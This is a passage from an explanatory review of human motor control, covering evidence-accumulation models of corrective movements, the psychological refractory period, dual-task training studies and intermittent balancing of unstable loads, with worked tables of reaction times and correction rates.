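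However, their group had also found that the size of the error when people began a correction varied widely, with a roughly normal distribution. If people began correcting when the error passed a fixed threshold, the errors should cluster just above it, although the cluster would blur if errors grew by different amounts during the reaction time. According to Markkula and colleagues, the group's 1993 study, led by Miall, found that neither a refractory period nor a dead zone fully explained the data.

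### Evidence that builds up

Markkula and colleagues proposed that people accumulate evidence of error before making a correction. They borrowed the idea from research on simple decisions, such as judging which way dots are moving. In these tasks, activity in some brain cells rises until it reaches a fixed level, and the person or animal then responds. Clearer evidence makes the activity rise faster.

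In their tracking model, the evidence is the difference between the error a person sees and the error they expected to see at that moment. If A is the accumulated evidence, ε is this difference and k is a gain, then

dA/dt = kε + noise

When A reaches +1 or −1, the person starts a correction in the matching direction, and A returns to zero. The error can be to the left or right, so evidence in one direction cancels evidence in the other.

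Without noise, a constant ε takes 1/(kε) seconds to reach the bound. Markkula and colleagues' example of tracking with a computer mouse uses a gain of 20, so an ε of 1 triggers a correction in 50 ms and an ε of 0.1 takes 500 ms. The example also allows 50 ms for perception and 100 ms for the movement to start:

| Constant prediction error (arbitrary units) | Time to reach the bound | Total reaction time |
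|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 ms | 175 ms |
| 1 | 50 ms | 200 ms |
| 0.5 | 100 ms | 250 ms |
| 0.2 | 250 ms | 400 ms |
| 0.1 | 500 ms | 650 ms |

With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the two smallest errors would never trigger a correction, and the other three would all trigger one immediately.

Each correction has a standard shape. In the mouse example, it lasts 0.4 seconds and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve. Its size depends on the prediction error when the evidence reaches the bound. If a new correction starts before the last one has finished, the two movements add together, so a series of separate corrections can look smooth.

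The person also predicts how the correction will reduce the error. At first the predicted error equals the current one, because the correction has had no visible effect yet. After 150 ms the predicted error starts to fall, and it reaches zero when the step should be complete. If the correction works, the visible error matches the predicted one, and no new evidence builds up. Without this prediction, the person would keep responding to an error of 1 for the 150 ms it stayed visible after the first correction was triggered. At 50 ms per correction, they would trigger about three more.

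This prediction is simpler than the one in the event-driven model, because the person only needs to have learned how a typical correction reduces an error and doesn't have to simulate the controlled object. The predictions for several corrections add together just as the movements do.

### A moving target and an apparent dead zone

If an error starts at zero and grows at a steady speed v, the same equation gives accumulated evidence of kvt²/2 after time t. The evidence reaches 1 when t is √(2/(kv)), and the error at that moment is √(2v/k). Making the target four times as fast therefore halves the wait and doubles the error.

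This may explain why the dead zones of Wolpert and colleagues' two subjects became 1.75 and 2 times as wide when the disturbance ran three times as fast. The equation predicts that the error at which a correction starts will grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only two people, and the study's measure of a dead zone isn't quite the same as the error that triggers a correction.

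Accumulation might even explain why small hidden zones seemed to have no effect. Suppose a person normally starts a correction when a steadily growing error reaches 2 mm. Most of the evidence comes from the later, larger errors, so hiding the smallest ones changes little:

| Width of hidden zone on each side | Error when the correction starts |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.5 mm | 2.06 mm |
| 1 mm | 2.24 mm |
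| 2 mm | 2.83 mm |
| 4 mm | 4.47 mm |

An experimenter could easily miss the first two increases and conclude that tracking began to suffer only when the hidden zone was 1 or 2 mm wide. Wolpert and colleagues compared a line with one bend to a straight line, but not to a smooth curve like this, so their results don't rule out accumulation without a true dead zone. The general version of Markkula and colleagues' model can also include a dead zone, by ignoring very small prediction errors.

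Navas found that people's correction rate changed little with the target's speed, which is harder for accumulation to explain. According to the equation, doubling the speed should cut the wait to 71%, while under a simple threshold the wait would halve.

### Car steering as a series of steps

Markkula and colleagues tested their ideas with two sets of recordings from a driving simulator. In one, 15 members of the public drove along a straight rural road at an average of 97 km/h. In the other, eight professional test drivers went round a circle of packed snow with an inner radius of 50 m, as fast as they could without losing control. They averaged 43 km/h.

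The recorded angle of the steering wheel stayed the same between successive readings 91.1% of the time on the straight road and 45.8% of the time on the circle. These figures may overstate how often drivers paused, because the sensor recorded the angle in steps of 0.1 degrees and took 60 readings a second. If the wheel turned steadily at 1 degree a second, the recorded angle would change only ten times a second, so the wheel would appear still 83% of the time.

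The researchers then tried to rebuild the recordings from standard steps, each lasting 0.4 seconds. They looked for peaks in steering speed, placed a step at each peak and calculated the step sizes that gave the best match:

| Task | Steps per second | Reconstruction error, 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1.1 | No more than 0.33 degrees |
| Circle | 2.0 | No more than 5.0 degrees |

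The matches are good for so few steps, but they don't prove that drivers planned each step separately. The number of steps depends on how much the researchers smooth the record before looking for peaks. With less smoothing, they found more steps and got a closer match, but some of the extra steps were large movements in opposite directions that nearly cancelled each other out. A continuous controller with noise would also produce peaks in steering speed, and the researchers didn't test how well the same method could rebuild its output.

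An existing steering rule, which uses the directions of a near point and a far point on the road, predicted the size of separate steering steps better than it predicted steering speed at every moment. The difference was statistically significant in both tasks, but both uses of the rule left much of the variation unexplained. The comparison also favoured the step version, which had to predict only the size of each step, while the continuous version also had to account for periods when the wheel was still.

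Adding the drivers' predictions improved the estimates of step size a little further, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, even with the two tasks combined (p = 0.08). The steering data therefore provide little support for the idea that people respond to prediction error rather than to the error itself.

### The time between steering adjustments

The intervals between steps had a roughly log-normal distribution, with most fairly short and a few much longer. Accumulation with noise typically produces this kind of distribution, whereas a strict timer would make all the intervals equal.

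Markkula and colleagues compared accumulation with a noisy threshold on the straight-road data. In the threshold model, a driver made a new adjustment once a minimum wait had passed and the prediction error plus random noise exceeded a set level. They simulated 30 minutes of driving with each model, counted how often each combination of interval and step size occurred, and used χ² to measure the mismatch with the human data. Accumulation fit better, with a χ² of 451 compared with 593 for the threshold model, even though the threshold model had one more adjustable setting.

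The threshold model made most of its adjustments just after the minimum wait ended. It also failed to reproduce the large adjustments that people sometimes made after a long interval. The way noise was added to the model may partly explain these shortcomings. Noise that changes at every instant has many chances to push a small error over the threshold as soon as the wait ends. Noise that changes more slowly might produce a wider spread of intervals.

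The test was also weak for long refractory periods, because the initial search tried minimum waits of only 0, 100 and 200 ms, whereas double-step experiments suggest 250 to 550 ms. The researchers fitted one set of values to all 15 drivers, so some of the spread in the data may come from differences between people rather than noise in each person's decisions.

In both driving tasks, steps tended to get smaller as the interval grew beyond half a second. Accumulation also explains this, because a small error takes longer to trigger a correction. At shorter intervals on the circle, steps instead got larger as the interval grew. The model can produce this too, because noise sometimes triggers a correction before much error has developed.

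Markkula and colleagues cite three other models that don't use fixed thresholds. Two are Zgonnikov and colleagues' models of pendulum balancing, in which errors and noise together push a resting system into brief activity. In the third, Sakaguchi and colleagues' tracking model, the length of each period of control depends on how accurately the person has been predicting the target. Markkula and colleagues see these results as part of a growing but preliminary case against thresholds.

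### A limit without a fixed wait

If a correction starts when accumulated error reaches a threshold, corrections need not be separated by a fixed minimum interval. A large unexpected error would quickly trigger another correction even if the person had just made one, because the new movement can begin before the last one ends. Two corrections a second might be typical for small errors even if people can make more.

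Markkula and colleagues suggest that accumulation also creates refractory pauses whose length varies with the task, which might explain why van de Kamp and colleagues found longer pauses with systems that were harder to control. But the noise-free example doesn't produce the late second response in a double step. Suppose the target jumps by 1 unit and returns 100 ms later. The person triggers the first correction 100 ms after the first jump, and the accumulated evidence resets to zero. They perceive the second jump at 150 ms, the evidence reaches the opposite bound at 200 ms, and they start the second correction at 300 ms, so both reaction times are 200 ms.

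The model might do better if the evidence didn't return to zero after a correction. A reversal would then have to cancel the leftover evidence before building up its own, while a second jump in the same direction would need less new evidence. This could explain why people using first- and second-order systems were measurably late only for reversals. But cancelling the leftover evidence from a jump of the same size would take no longer than the first build-up. With the zero-order system, the maximum extra delay was 157 ms, so the first build-up would have to take at least that long. The first reaction time was only 176 ms, which would leave at most 19 ms for seeing the jump and starting the movement, and that is far too short.

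Accumulation is therefore a promising explanation of when people usually make corrections, but something else must explain why second responses come late. Part of the reason could be that people have to choose responses one at a time, if they can gather evidence for the next correction while still choosing the last. Evidence would then reach the bound sooner after a larger second jump, but the person might still have to wait before responding.

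The steering rates fit this distinction between usual timing and a limit. Drivers on the straight road made 1.1 adjustments a second, while those on the snow-covered circle made 2.0. Different people did the two tasks, but the drivers on the straight road probably made fewer adjustments because they needed fewer, rather than because they couldn't make them any faster.

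## Whether practice can remove the refractory delay

Practice might help a person correct more often, but how much depends on why second responses come late. The brain may be unable to choose two responses at once, in which case practice could shorten the delay but not remove it. Alternatively, the brain may be able to choose both at once, but slowly, because the two choices share a limited capacity. Or people may hold back the second response as a strategy, which they could drop.

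### Sharing capacity between two choices

In a capacity-sharing model, people can choose two responses at the same time, but each choice is slower because the two share a fixed amount of mental capacity. Navon and Miller (2002) showed in *Queuing or sharing?* that sharing could explain most of the findings that psychologists had taken as support for a queue. They fitted both models to representative data, and both fit well. Tombu and Jolicoeur proposed a capacity-sharing model in 2003.

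The worked example used earlier for the queue, with 100 ms for perception, 150 ms for choice and 100 ms for execution, shows why the two are hard to tell apart. If the second signal arrives 50 ms after the first, the person is ready to start the second choice with 100 ms of the first still to do. Suppose the two choices then share capacity equally. The first takes another 200 ms instead of 100. Meanwhile the second gets through 100 ms of its own work, and it does the last 50 ms at full speed. It ends 400 ms after the first signal, just as it would in a queue, so the second response comes at the same time in both models. Only the first response differs:

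| Stimulus interval | Second reaction time, queue or sharing | First reaction time, queue | First reaction time, first task gets 75% | First reaction time, first task gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 500 ms | 350 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms |
| 50 ms | 450 ms | 350 ms | 383 ms | 450 ms |
| 100 ms | 400 ms | 350 ms | 367 ms | 400 ms |
| 150 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |

A slower first response at short intervals is therefore a sign of sharing. The absence of slowing is weaker evidence against sharing, because a person could give nearly all the capacity to the first choice, which is close to a strict queue, where the first choice gets all of it.

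First responses do sometimes slow. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, asked 44 people to judge two characters in a row, classifying letters as vowels or consonants and digits as odd or even. The first response took 1,063 ms when the second character followed after 50 ms, and 967 ms when it followed after 2 seconds. People also made fewer errors on the first response at the shortest interval, 3.8% compared with 6.0%, and Hirsch and colleagues suggest they were being more careful. But the intervals came in random order, so people could only have become more careful after the second character appeared, and sharing remains a possible explanation.

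Capacity sharing explains the joystick results poorly. If two equally difficult corrections shared capacity equally, the first would be as late as the second. In van de Kamp and colleagues' experiment, only the second was late, so people evidently gave the first correction all or nearly all of whatever capacity both needed.

### Holding the second response back

Meyer and Kieras (1997) argued in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* that people can choose two responses at once without slowing either choice. Their model represents a skill as a set of rules, such as "if the tone is high, press the left key", and can apply the rules for two tasks at the same time. They attributed delays to limits on what the eyes, hands and voice can do at once, and to the way people schedule their responses to suit the priorities of the tasks.

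In most double-response experiments, the experimenter tells people to answer the first signal first, because an easy second response might otherwise come out too soon. Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, explain that the model prevents this by choosing the second response as soon as it can but not sending it to the hand or voice until the first task has reached a set point. This makes the second response late even though neither choice was delayed.

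This strategy and a queue both produce a slope of −1, but they differ when the second choice is harder. In a queue, extra choosing time delays the second response by the same amount at every interval. Under the strategy, the person chooses first and then waits to release the response. If a finished choice would have waited 60 ms for release, 50 ms of extra choosing does not delay the response. McCann and Johnston's experiment with shuffled keys fitted the queue. Meyer and Kieras found other experiments in which the added time shrank at short intervals, though Byrne and Anderson describe such cases as rare.

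Byrne and Anderson built a rival model in which people perceive, think and move at the same time but apply only one mental rule at a time. In three experiments that required harder thinking, they also found that people did not do the thinking for the two tasks at the same time. Even if people can make two simple choices at once, they may not be able to do so with harder ones.

The joystick participants weren't told to hold back any responses and were trying to follow every jump as quickly as they could, so a strategy for obeying task priorities doesn't explain why they were late. But one hand can't push in two directions at once, and both models include a limit of this kind. In Byrne and Anderson's version, the hand can prepare only one movement at a time, and each feature of the movement, such as which finger to use, takes 50 ms to prepare. A movement with three features would therefore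 occupy the hand for 150 ms, even if the person had already chosen the next movement. This is close to the 157 ms maximum delay with a zero-order joystick, though that may be a coincidence because a joystick push isn't a keypress. With such a limit, a tracker could be refractory without a central bottleneck, and practice in choosing might not help.

### What training achieved

The longest training study, *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston, 1999), found that practice shortened the delay but eliminated it in only one of six people. The participants trained for 36 sessions to answer a sound with a spoken word and then a visual signal with a keypress. The delay in the second response fell from 353 ms in the first session to about 40 ms. When the researchers made individual stages of the tasks harder, the pattern of delays was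 still consistent with the tasks queuing.

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, got closer to zero with far less practice. Their participants said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to match the position of a letter O. Both signals came together. The experimenters asked for speed on both tasks, didn't say which response should come first, and paid participants for responding about as fast as they did when only one signal came. In a later experiment the O had four possible positions, and the rule linking positions to fingers was scrambled.

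| Training | People analysed | Sessions | Extra time early in training | Extra time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Selst and colleagues | 6 | 36 | 353 ms | about 40 ms |
| Schumacher and colleagues, matching keys | 7 | 5 | Keypress 46 ms, voice 121 ms | Keypress 4 ms, voice 11 ms |
| Schumacher and colleagues, scrambled keys | 11 | 6 | Keypress 292 ms, voice 522 ms | Keypress 56 ms, voice 96 ms |

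The figure for Van Selst and colleagues compares short with long intervals between the signals, while the others compare doing both tasks with doing one task repeatedly. The 4 and 11 ms differences were not statistically significant, but seven people is a small group for detecting differences of that size.

With the scrambled keys, participants differed so much that the average is misleading. By the last session, doing both tasks added an average of 14 ms per response for five of the 11, compared with 171 ms for another four. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the difference to daring and cautious scheduling. However, the cautious group was also slower when doing one task alone, so its members may have just needed longer to choose a response.

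To show that people could bring the delay back, the researchers gave the first group one more session. The tone now came 50 ms to 1 second before the O, and people had to answer the tone first. Their keypresses were again much slower when the O followed closely, and keypress errors rose from 2.6% at the longest interval to 12% at the shortest. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the instructions, not a fixed bottleneck, had caused the delay.

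### A queue too short to notice

Defenders of the bottleneck reply that training may shorten the central stage until the two choices no longer overlap. By the end of training with matching keys, people pressed the key after 283 ms and spoke after 456 ms. If they chose the key between 100 and 150 ms after the signals appeared and started choosing the word at 200 ms, neither choice would have to wait, even if the brain could make only one at a time. Psychologists call this a latent bottleneck.

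The extra session doesn't rule it out, because the researchers changed both the timing and the instructions. Presenting the tone earlier may have made the two choices overlap, which would restore the delay without any change of strategy. Changing the timing alone would be more informative. In the example, a tone that came 100 ms before the O would make both choices start at the same moment, so one of them would have to wait at least 50 ms. If people still answered both signals without delay, at every interval and with equal priority, they would have to be choosing two responses at once.

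The scrambled-key results are harder to explain away, because the two responses took about the same time. For the five best performers, doing both tasks together added 14 ms per response, or 28 ms across the two. If both choices were ready to begin at the same moment, the second could have waited at most about 28 ms, which is very little time for choosing a key by a scrambled rule. But similar reaction times don't guarantee that they were, since hearing a tone may take a different time from seeing a letter, and starting to speak may take a different time from pressing a key.

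Another test is to train people on one task and then measure the delay when they do both. If the tasks queue, practising only the first should shorten the delay. Practising only the second should speed up the second response by the same amount at every interval and leave the delay unchanged. If people instead learn to combine the tasks, they should need to practise them together to shorten the delay. Ruthruff, Van Selst and colleagues (2006) used this method in *How does practice reduce dual-task interference*. When the sound came first, shorter processing stages explained all the improvement. When the visual signal came first, shorter stages explained the improvement for most people, but several participants seemed to have avoided the queue by making a task automatic.

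With practice, some people may be able to remove the refractory delay in some pairs of tasks. They are probably a minority, since Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington (2006) note in *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* that practice can greatly reduce interference but typically leaves some behind.

### Responses that resemble the signal

People may be able to skip the central stage when the signal itself indicates the response, as when they repeat a word they hear. In 1973 Greenwald and Shulman reported that the delay disappeared when people moved a switch in the direction of an arrow and then repeated a spoken letter. Lien, Proctor and Allen tried these tasks again in 2002 and found a delay, so matching the response to the signal doesn't reliably remove it.

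Practice can make the refractory delay much smaller. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* (Hirsch and Koch, 2024) describes an experiment in which people heard a tone in one ear and had to look at a square and press a key on that side. They responded 42 ms more slowly when doing both than when doing one. When they crossed their hands, so that the hand on the side of the tone pressed the key on the other side, the slowdown rose to 197 ms.

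Such results suggest that some of the delay comes from crosstalk, in which information from one task leaks into the other. Thinking "left" for the eyes makes it harder to think "right" for the hand. Crosstalk might also help explain why reversals cause longer delays in tracking than jumps in the same direction. The two corrections conflict when a target jumps right and then back, but not when it jumps right twice.

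Moving a zero-order joystick towards a target resembles the signal about as closely as a response can, yet the second response is still late. The resemblance is weaker with a second-order system, because the person must also push the joystick the opposite way to stop the movement. Easy rules linking signal to response may therefore shorten the delay in tracking, but they evidently don't remove it in people with little practice.

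### Deciding which task comes first

Recent studies have looked at how people control whole tasks as well as single responses. Hirsch and Koch argue in a review that people keep a plan of which two tasks they are doing and in what order, separate from the rules for each task. In one experiment they describe, people judged a letter and a colour in an order that could change from trial to trial. After a change of order, the first response was 124 ms slower and the second 117 ms slower. A passive queue that takes signals as they arrive would not cause this slowing.

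Assink and Strobach (2026), in *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment*, found that practice reduces the extra time people take to respond when the order of two tasks changes. People responded to a digit and a tone, and a shape shown beforehand indicated which would come first. Over four sessions of 720 trials, the extra time fell from about 100 ms to 37 ms in the 17 people with usable results. In first responses after training, it was 34 ms for people who had practised both tasks together and 75 ms for people who had practised them separately. Those who practised the tasks together had evidently learned something about coordinating them, beyond doing each one faster. But the signals were always 200 ms apart, so the experiment couldn't measure how the refractory delay itself changed.

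A tracker does the same task throughout and takes the errors in the order they arrive, so these added delays should matter little, but the refractory delay remains without them. In half of Hirsch, Koch and Bock's trials, people did the same task twice, such as judging two letters. They responded faster than when they switched tasks, but shortening the interval between the two stimuli slowed the second response by much the same amount either way.

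People may also combine the same two tasks differently from one trial to the next. Den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, used scalp recordings from 24 people who pressed one key for the colour of a square and another for the pitch of a tone. They trained a computer program to detect when perception, a central step and the response step began in each task, using trials in which the tone came 1,200 ms after the square. They then applied it to trials with a 300 ms interval.

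The steps came in six different orders. In some trials, every step of the first task had begun before people started to perceive the tone. In others the tasks overlapped, and in one of the six orders the central step for the tone began before the central step for the square. People differed in how often they showed each order. The average reaction time for the first task was almost the same at both intervals, 567 and 571 ms, but at the short interval it varied considerably with the order of the steps.

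Den Otter and colleagues regard the orders as strategies, though not necessarily deliberate ones, and as evidence against a fixed bottleneck. Some of the variation has a simpler explanation. The tone always came 300 ms after the square on these trials, so when people dealt with the square quickly, its steps were already under way when the tone arrived. The trials without overlap were faster and less accurate, as hasty responses would be. The program detects when a step begins but not when it ends, so it can't show directly that people were making two choices at once. The clearest challenge to a strict queue is the trials in which the central step for the second signal began first, since a queue would normally handle the earlier signal first.

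### Corrections that nobody can rehearse

Training can work even when people can't predict what comes next. Schumacher's participants never knew which tone or position would appear, yet they learned to respond to both with almost no delay. But they had only three tones and three or four positions to learn, and by the end they had practised each response hundreds of times. A person steering in gusts has to correct errors that vary widely in size and speed, and may never meet exactly the same one twice.

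A tracker can practise the rule for turning an error into a correction. With a zero-order system, the rule is simple and the same for every error, so practice might considerably shorten the time taken to choose a correction. With a second-order system, the person has to learn many more combinations of error and velocity. Practice with a repeating target would not test either case fairly because, as Craik pointed out, people can then plan their movements in advance.

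People in the joystick experiments had practised for less than ten minutes, so their delays may be typical only of beginners. Training in Van Selst and colleagues' study reduced the delay to about 11% of its original size. The same reduction would cut the maximum extra delay from 157 ms to about 18 ms with a zero-order system and from 263 ms to about 30 ms with the unstable second-order one, and few experiments could detect delays that short.

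Practice is unlikely to reduce the delay in tracking as much as it did in the successful training studies, partly because a tracker uses the same eyes and the same hand for every correction. In those studies, people heard one signal and saw the other, and they answered one by voice and the other by hand. Ruthruff, Johnston and Van Selst reported in 2001 that practice reduced the delay less when both responses were manual.

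The timing of the delay also differs. In a queue for choosing responses, the first choice must end before the first response starts, so a second signal that arrives after that response has started should not have to wait. Consistent with this, Hirsch, Koch and Bock found that the second response got faster as the second signal came later, but did not get much faster once the signal came later than a point about 310 ms before the first response. They take this to mean that the first choice ends about 300 ms before its response. The queue equation gives a somewhat later time, because the 310 ms must also include the time taken to perceive the second signal.

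In the joystick task, people responded late to the second jump even when it came after the hand had normally begun to move. With second-order systems, the average first reaction time was about 280 ms, but second responses were late even when the jumps were up to 550 ms apart. Variation in the first reaction time could explain a small overlap, but probably not one of 270 ms. Something besides the initial choice must have delayed the second response, such as planning the counter-push or replacing a movement already in progress. Choosing faster would not necessarily shorten that part of the delay. People would have to learn to abandon one movement and start its opposite with the same hand, which none of these training studies asked them to practise.

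## How the interval between corrections limits what people can control

Practice probably can't remove the refractory delay in tracking, so the delay limits how often people can respond to changes they didn't foresee. If every correction had to wait for the refractory duration to end, dividing one second by that duration would give the highest possible correction rate. The double-step joystick experiment provides an upper and a lower estimate of the duration for each kind of system:

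| System | Upper estimate | Corrections per second | Lower estimate | Corrections per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 250 ms | 4.0 | 157 ms | 6.4 |
| First-order | 350 ms | 2.9 | 204 ms | 4.9 |
| Second-order | 550 ms | 1.8 | 256–263 ms | 3.8–3.9 |

Van de Kamp and colleagues use the upper estimates, which give roughly four, three and two corrections a second.

The experiment measured how long one correction delays the next, and the division assumes that the same delay applies throughout a long series. It also treats every correction as a reversal, although people using first- and second-order systems showed no measurable delay when the target kept going. Finally, it assumes that the next error is large enough to trigger a correction as soon as the wait ends. Small errors may take longer to trigger one, which would lower the actual rate.

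### The fastest change a person can follow

To follow something that swings back and forth, a person needs at least two readings per swing, one for each direction. Two readings a second are therefore too few for any swing faster than 1 Hz. Suppose one target swings 10 mm to either side of the centre at 0.5 Hz and another does so at 1.5 Hz:

| Time | Position of 0.5 Hz target | Position of 1.5 Hz target | Reading taken |
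|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 mm right | 10 mm right | Yes |
| 0.25 s | 7 mm right | 7 mm left | No |
| 0.5 s | Centre | Centre | Yes |
| 0.75 s | 7 mm left | 7 mm right | No |
| 1 s | 10 mm left | 10 mm left | Yes |

Both targets give the same readings, so a person who had only those readings couldn't tell which target to follow. Between readings, the two targets are on opposite sides of the centre, and a hand following the slow one would move the wrong way for the fast one.

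The 1 Hz ceiling is not absolute, because people can also see how fast a target is moving. At 0.5 seconds, the slow target is moving left at 31 mm a second and the fast one right at 94 mm a second. In theory, regular readings of both position and velocity could double the ceiling to 2 Hz.

In practice the limit is likely to be lower, because people have to act before they have the later readings. While a correction stays in force for half a second, the information it is based on is, on average, 250 ms older than when the correction began. With a feedback delay of 200 ms, the average total delay is 450 ms. By the earlier formula for late corrections, a full-sized correction shrinks a slow swing only if the swing's frequency is below 1/(6τ), where τ is the total delay. That limit is about 0.37 Hz for a person who corrects twice a second and 0.83 Hz for a continuous controller with the same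 feedback delay. The estimate is rough and assumes that neither controller predicts where the target will go, but it suggests that waiting between corrections could more than halve the range of frequencies at which a person can reduce unpredictable swings.

### An error that grows during the wait

Waiting costs more when the process is unstable. The unstable joystick system had a time constant of 0.92 seconds, so an uncorrected deviation grows as e^(t/0.92), where t is the time in seconds. The formula applies to a dot that is already moving away from the centre at the speed typical of a fall. A dot that starts off-centre but at rest takes longer to get going:

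| Time before the person responds | Growth if already falling | Growth from rest |
|---|---|---|
| 272 ms, an ordinary reaction | 1.3 times | 1.04 times |
| 535 ms, the longest delay estimated from the data | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 822 ms, a full 550 ms wait and then a reaction | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |

A deviation of 2 mm would grow to 2.7, 3.6 or 4.9 mm if the dot was already falling. The 535 ms figure is the second reaction time at an interval of zero, according to the line that van de Kamp and colleagues fitted. The 822 ms figure assumes a strict wait, which the data don't clearly support. Even with that wait, a deviation that starts small stays small, which helps explain how people could balance this system after only a few minutes of practice.

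A faster fall leaves much less room for delay. Morasso (2026), in *Cybernetics of Balance Control*, argues that people can balance an unstable object by feedback only if its time constant exceeds their feedback delay by some margin. He puts the delay at 200 to 250 ms when people use vision and touch. His two examples have time constants of about 300 ms and 70 ms. In the first, people steady a simulated mass that they hold through springs, and in the second they reach through a force field that pushes the hand further off course the more it strays. The table shows how a deviation would grow during a 250 ms delay, and during the same delay after a 250 ms wait:

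| Time constant | 250 ms delay | 250 ms wait and 250 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 920 ms | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 300 ms | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 70 ms | 36 times | 1,265 times |

Morasso's rule is stricter than the mathematics requires. A continuous controller that responds to position and velocity can in theory balance a frictionless load with a delay of up to about 1.4 times the time constant. But its gains would have to be almost exactly right, so a margin is sensible for people, whose muscles and senses are noisy.

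The 300 ms example also casts doubt on 550 ms as a general minimum for second-order systems. Some people learned to steady the mass by feedback, although a deviation would grow about sixfold if they took 550 ms to begin reacting. They may have kept the deviations very small, or felt through the springs that the mass was starting to move and responded without making a new choice.

### Balancing by taps

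If people can make only two or three new corrections a second, they should lose little by letting go of the joystick between corrections. Loram, Lakie and colleagues (2010), in *Human control of an inverted pendulum*, tested this by having 11 people balance a virtual pendulum with about the same time constant as a standing adult. They either held a sensitive joystick throughout or only tapped it gently, while an unpredictable disturbance pushed the pendulum. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The goal was to keep the dot in the centre of the screen, keep it still anywhere on the screen, or wait as long as possible before intervening.

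Everyone managed the tapping easily, and they controlled the dot slightly better with taps than with continuous contact. When they tried to keep it centred, it strayed 2.4 mm on average with taps and 3.3 mm with continuous contact. Across the first two goals, its speed averaged 4.4 mm a second with taps and 5.5 with continuous contact. The most common tapping rate was two a second, which fell to 0.6 a second when people waited as long as possible.

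In the full paper, published under the same main title in 2011, Loram, Gollee and colleagues also changed the joystick's gain, so that the same movement had a stronger or weaker effect on the pendulum. Tapping was more robust to these changes than continuous contact. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest this is because intermittent control makes the effects of an action easier to identify.

The experiment shows that people don't need continuous contact to balance a load of this kind. It doesn't show that people who keep hold of the joystick also correct intermittently, because only the instruction to tap forced people to act in separate bursts. A better clue is that, with both methods, Loram and colleagues found no significant relation between the joystick signal and the disturbance above 1 to 2 Hz. Two corrections a second would produce a limit in this region, but so would a continuous controller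 that filters out fast changes as noise.

The relation between disturbance and response was also at least as linear with taps as with continuous contact. Since the taps were separate by design, a linear relation is poor evidence that a person is correcting continuously.

People prefer to tap twice a second, but they may be able to go faster. They can keep the pendulum from falling off the screen with fewer taps, and did so with a median of 0.8 a second. At that rate, taps are about 1.25 seconds apart on average, long enough for the pendulum's deviation to grow almost fourfold as it falls. Van de Kamp and colleagues also think that people adapt the interval between corrections to the system rather than being held to a fixed physiological limit, because the refractory duration grew with system order.

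### What changes the tapping rate

In a follow-up, van de Kamp and Loram (2011), in *Do physiological time delays provide the reason for intermittent, visual-manual control?*, had ten people balance loads while the computer delayed the effect of the joystick:

| Added delay | Median time between taps | Taps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 375 ms | 2.7 |
| 125 ms | 450 ms | 2.2 |
| 250 ms | 550 ms | 1.8 |

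Each extra millisecond of feedback delay lengthened the time between taps by about 0.7 ms. If people had waited to see the full result of each tap before making the next, the time between taps should have lengthened by 1 ms. Van de Kamp and Loram conclude that the feedback delay determines the best interval between corrections. But people may also have tapped more cautiously because the delay made the task harder.

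The order and stability of the load had no effect on the tapping rate. This is hard to reconcile with the double-step results, in which the refractory duration rose from 350 ms for first-order systems to 550 ms for second-order systems. With no added delay, people tapped every 375 ms, too often for each tap to be a new choice followed by a 550 ms wait. One plan could include both a push and the tap that brakes it, in which case a person tapping every 375 ms might plan a new correction only every 750 ms.

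In an earlier experiment, Loram, Gawthrop and Lakie (2006) also found that the rhythm of people's adjustments hardly depended on the load. For *The frequency of human, manual adjustments in balancing an inverted pendulum*, they had people balance real pendulums through a spring that worked like the Achilles tendon. The pendulums differed in inertia, their resistance to being turned. Those with less inertia swayed further and were harder to keep up, but the average duration of an adjustment in one direction stayed at about 400 ms.

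From this they inferred an inbuilt limit of two to three adjustments a second. This is plausible, because quicker adjustments would have helped with the lighter pendulums, and people didn't make them. Loram's group had also used ultrasound on standing people and found bursts of calf muscle movement, typically two a second. However, a continuous controller with a fixed delay could also keep much the same rhythm with different loads, since the rhythm in the 2019 formula depends only on the delay. The results are good evidence that the person contributes more to the rhythm than the pendulum does, but not that each adjustment has to wait for the last.

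### When the controls are slower than the person

A control that is slow to operate can limit how often people make corrections more than the refractory period does. In *Human-Like Trajectories Generation via Receding Horizon Tracking Applied to the TickTacking Interface*, Masti, Menchetti and colleagues (2025) analysed an interface in which people steer a pointer by tapping rhythms on two buttons. Each command consists of two or three taps. The choice of buttons sets the direction, and the shorter the time between taps, the faster the pointer moves. A command can change the horizontal or the vertical speed, but not both, and the pointer keeps its velocity until the next command.

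Ten people first moved the pointer freely and then used it to follow a target. The researchers divided time into steps of 0.283 seconds and found an average of about eight steps between commands. That is roughly 2.3 seconds, or only 0.44 commands a second. At its average speed in free movement, the pointer would travel about 144 pixels (horizontal plus vertical distance) between commands.

The spread of intervals was nearly the same whether people were moving freely or following a target. Masti and colleagues suggest that the interval between control actions is a basic human property that doesn't depend on the task. The evidence is too narrow to support this, because both tasks used the same interface, which required people to compose a rhythm, enter it and watch where the pointer went. The joystick experiments show that the same kind of decision can take a fraction of the time with simpler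 controls.

The result is more useful as a warning to designers that someone who can choose two corrections a second gains little from that ability if the controls accept only one every two seconds. Counting button presses would overstate how often people can make corrections, because each command takes at least two presses.

### Braking soon after another response

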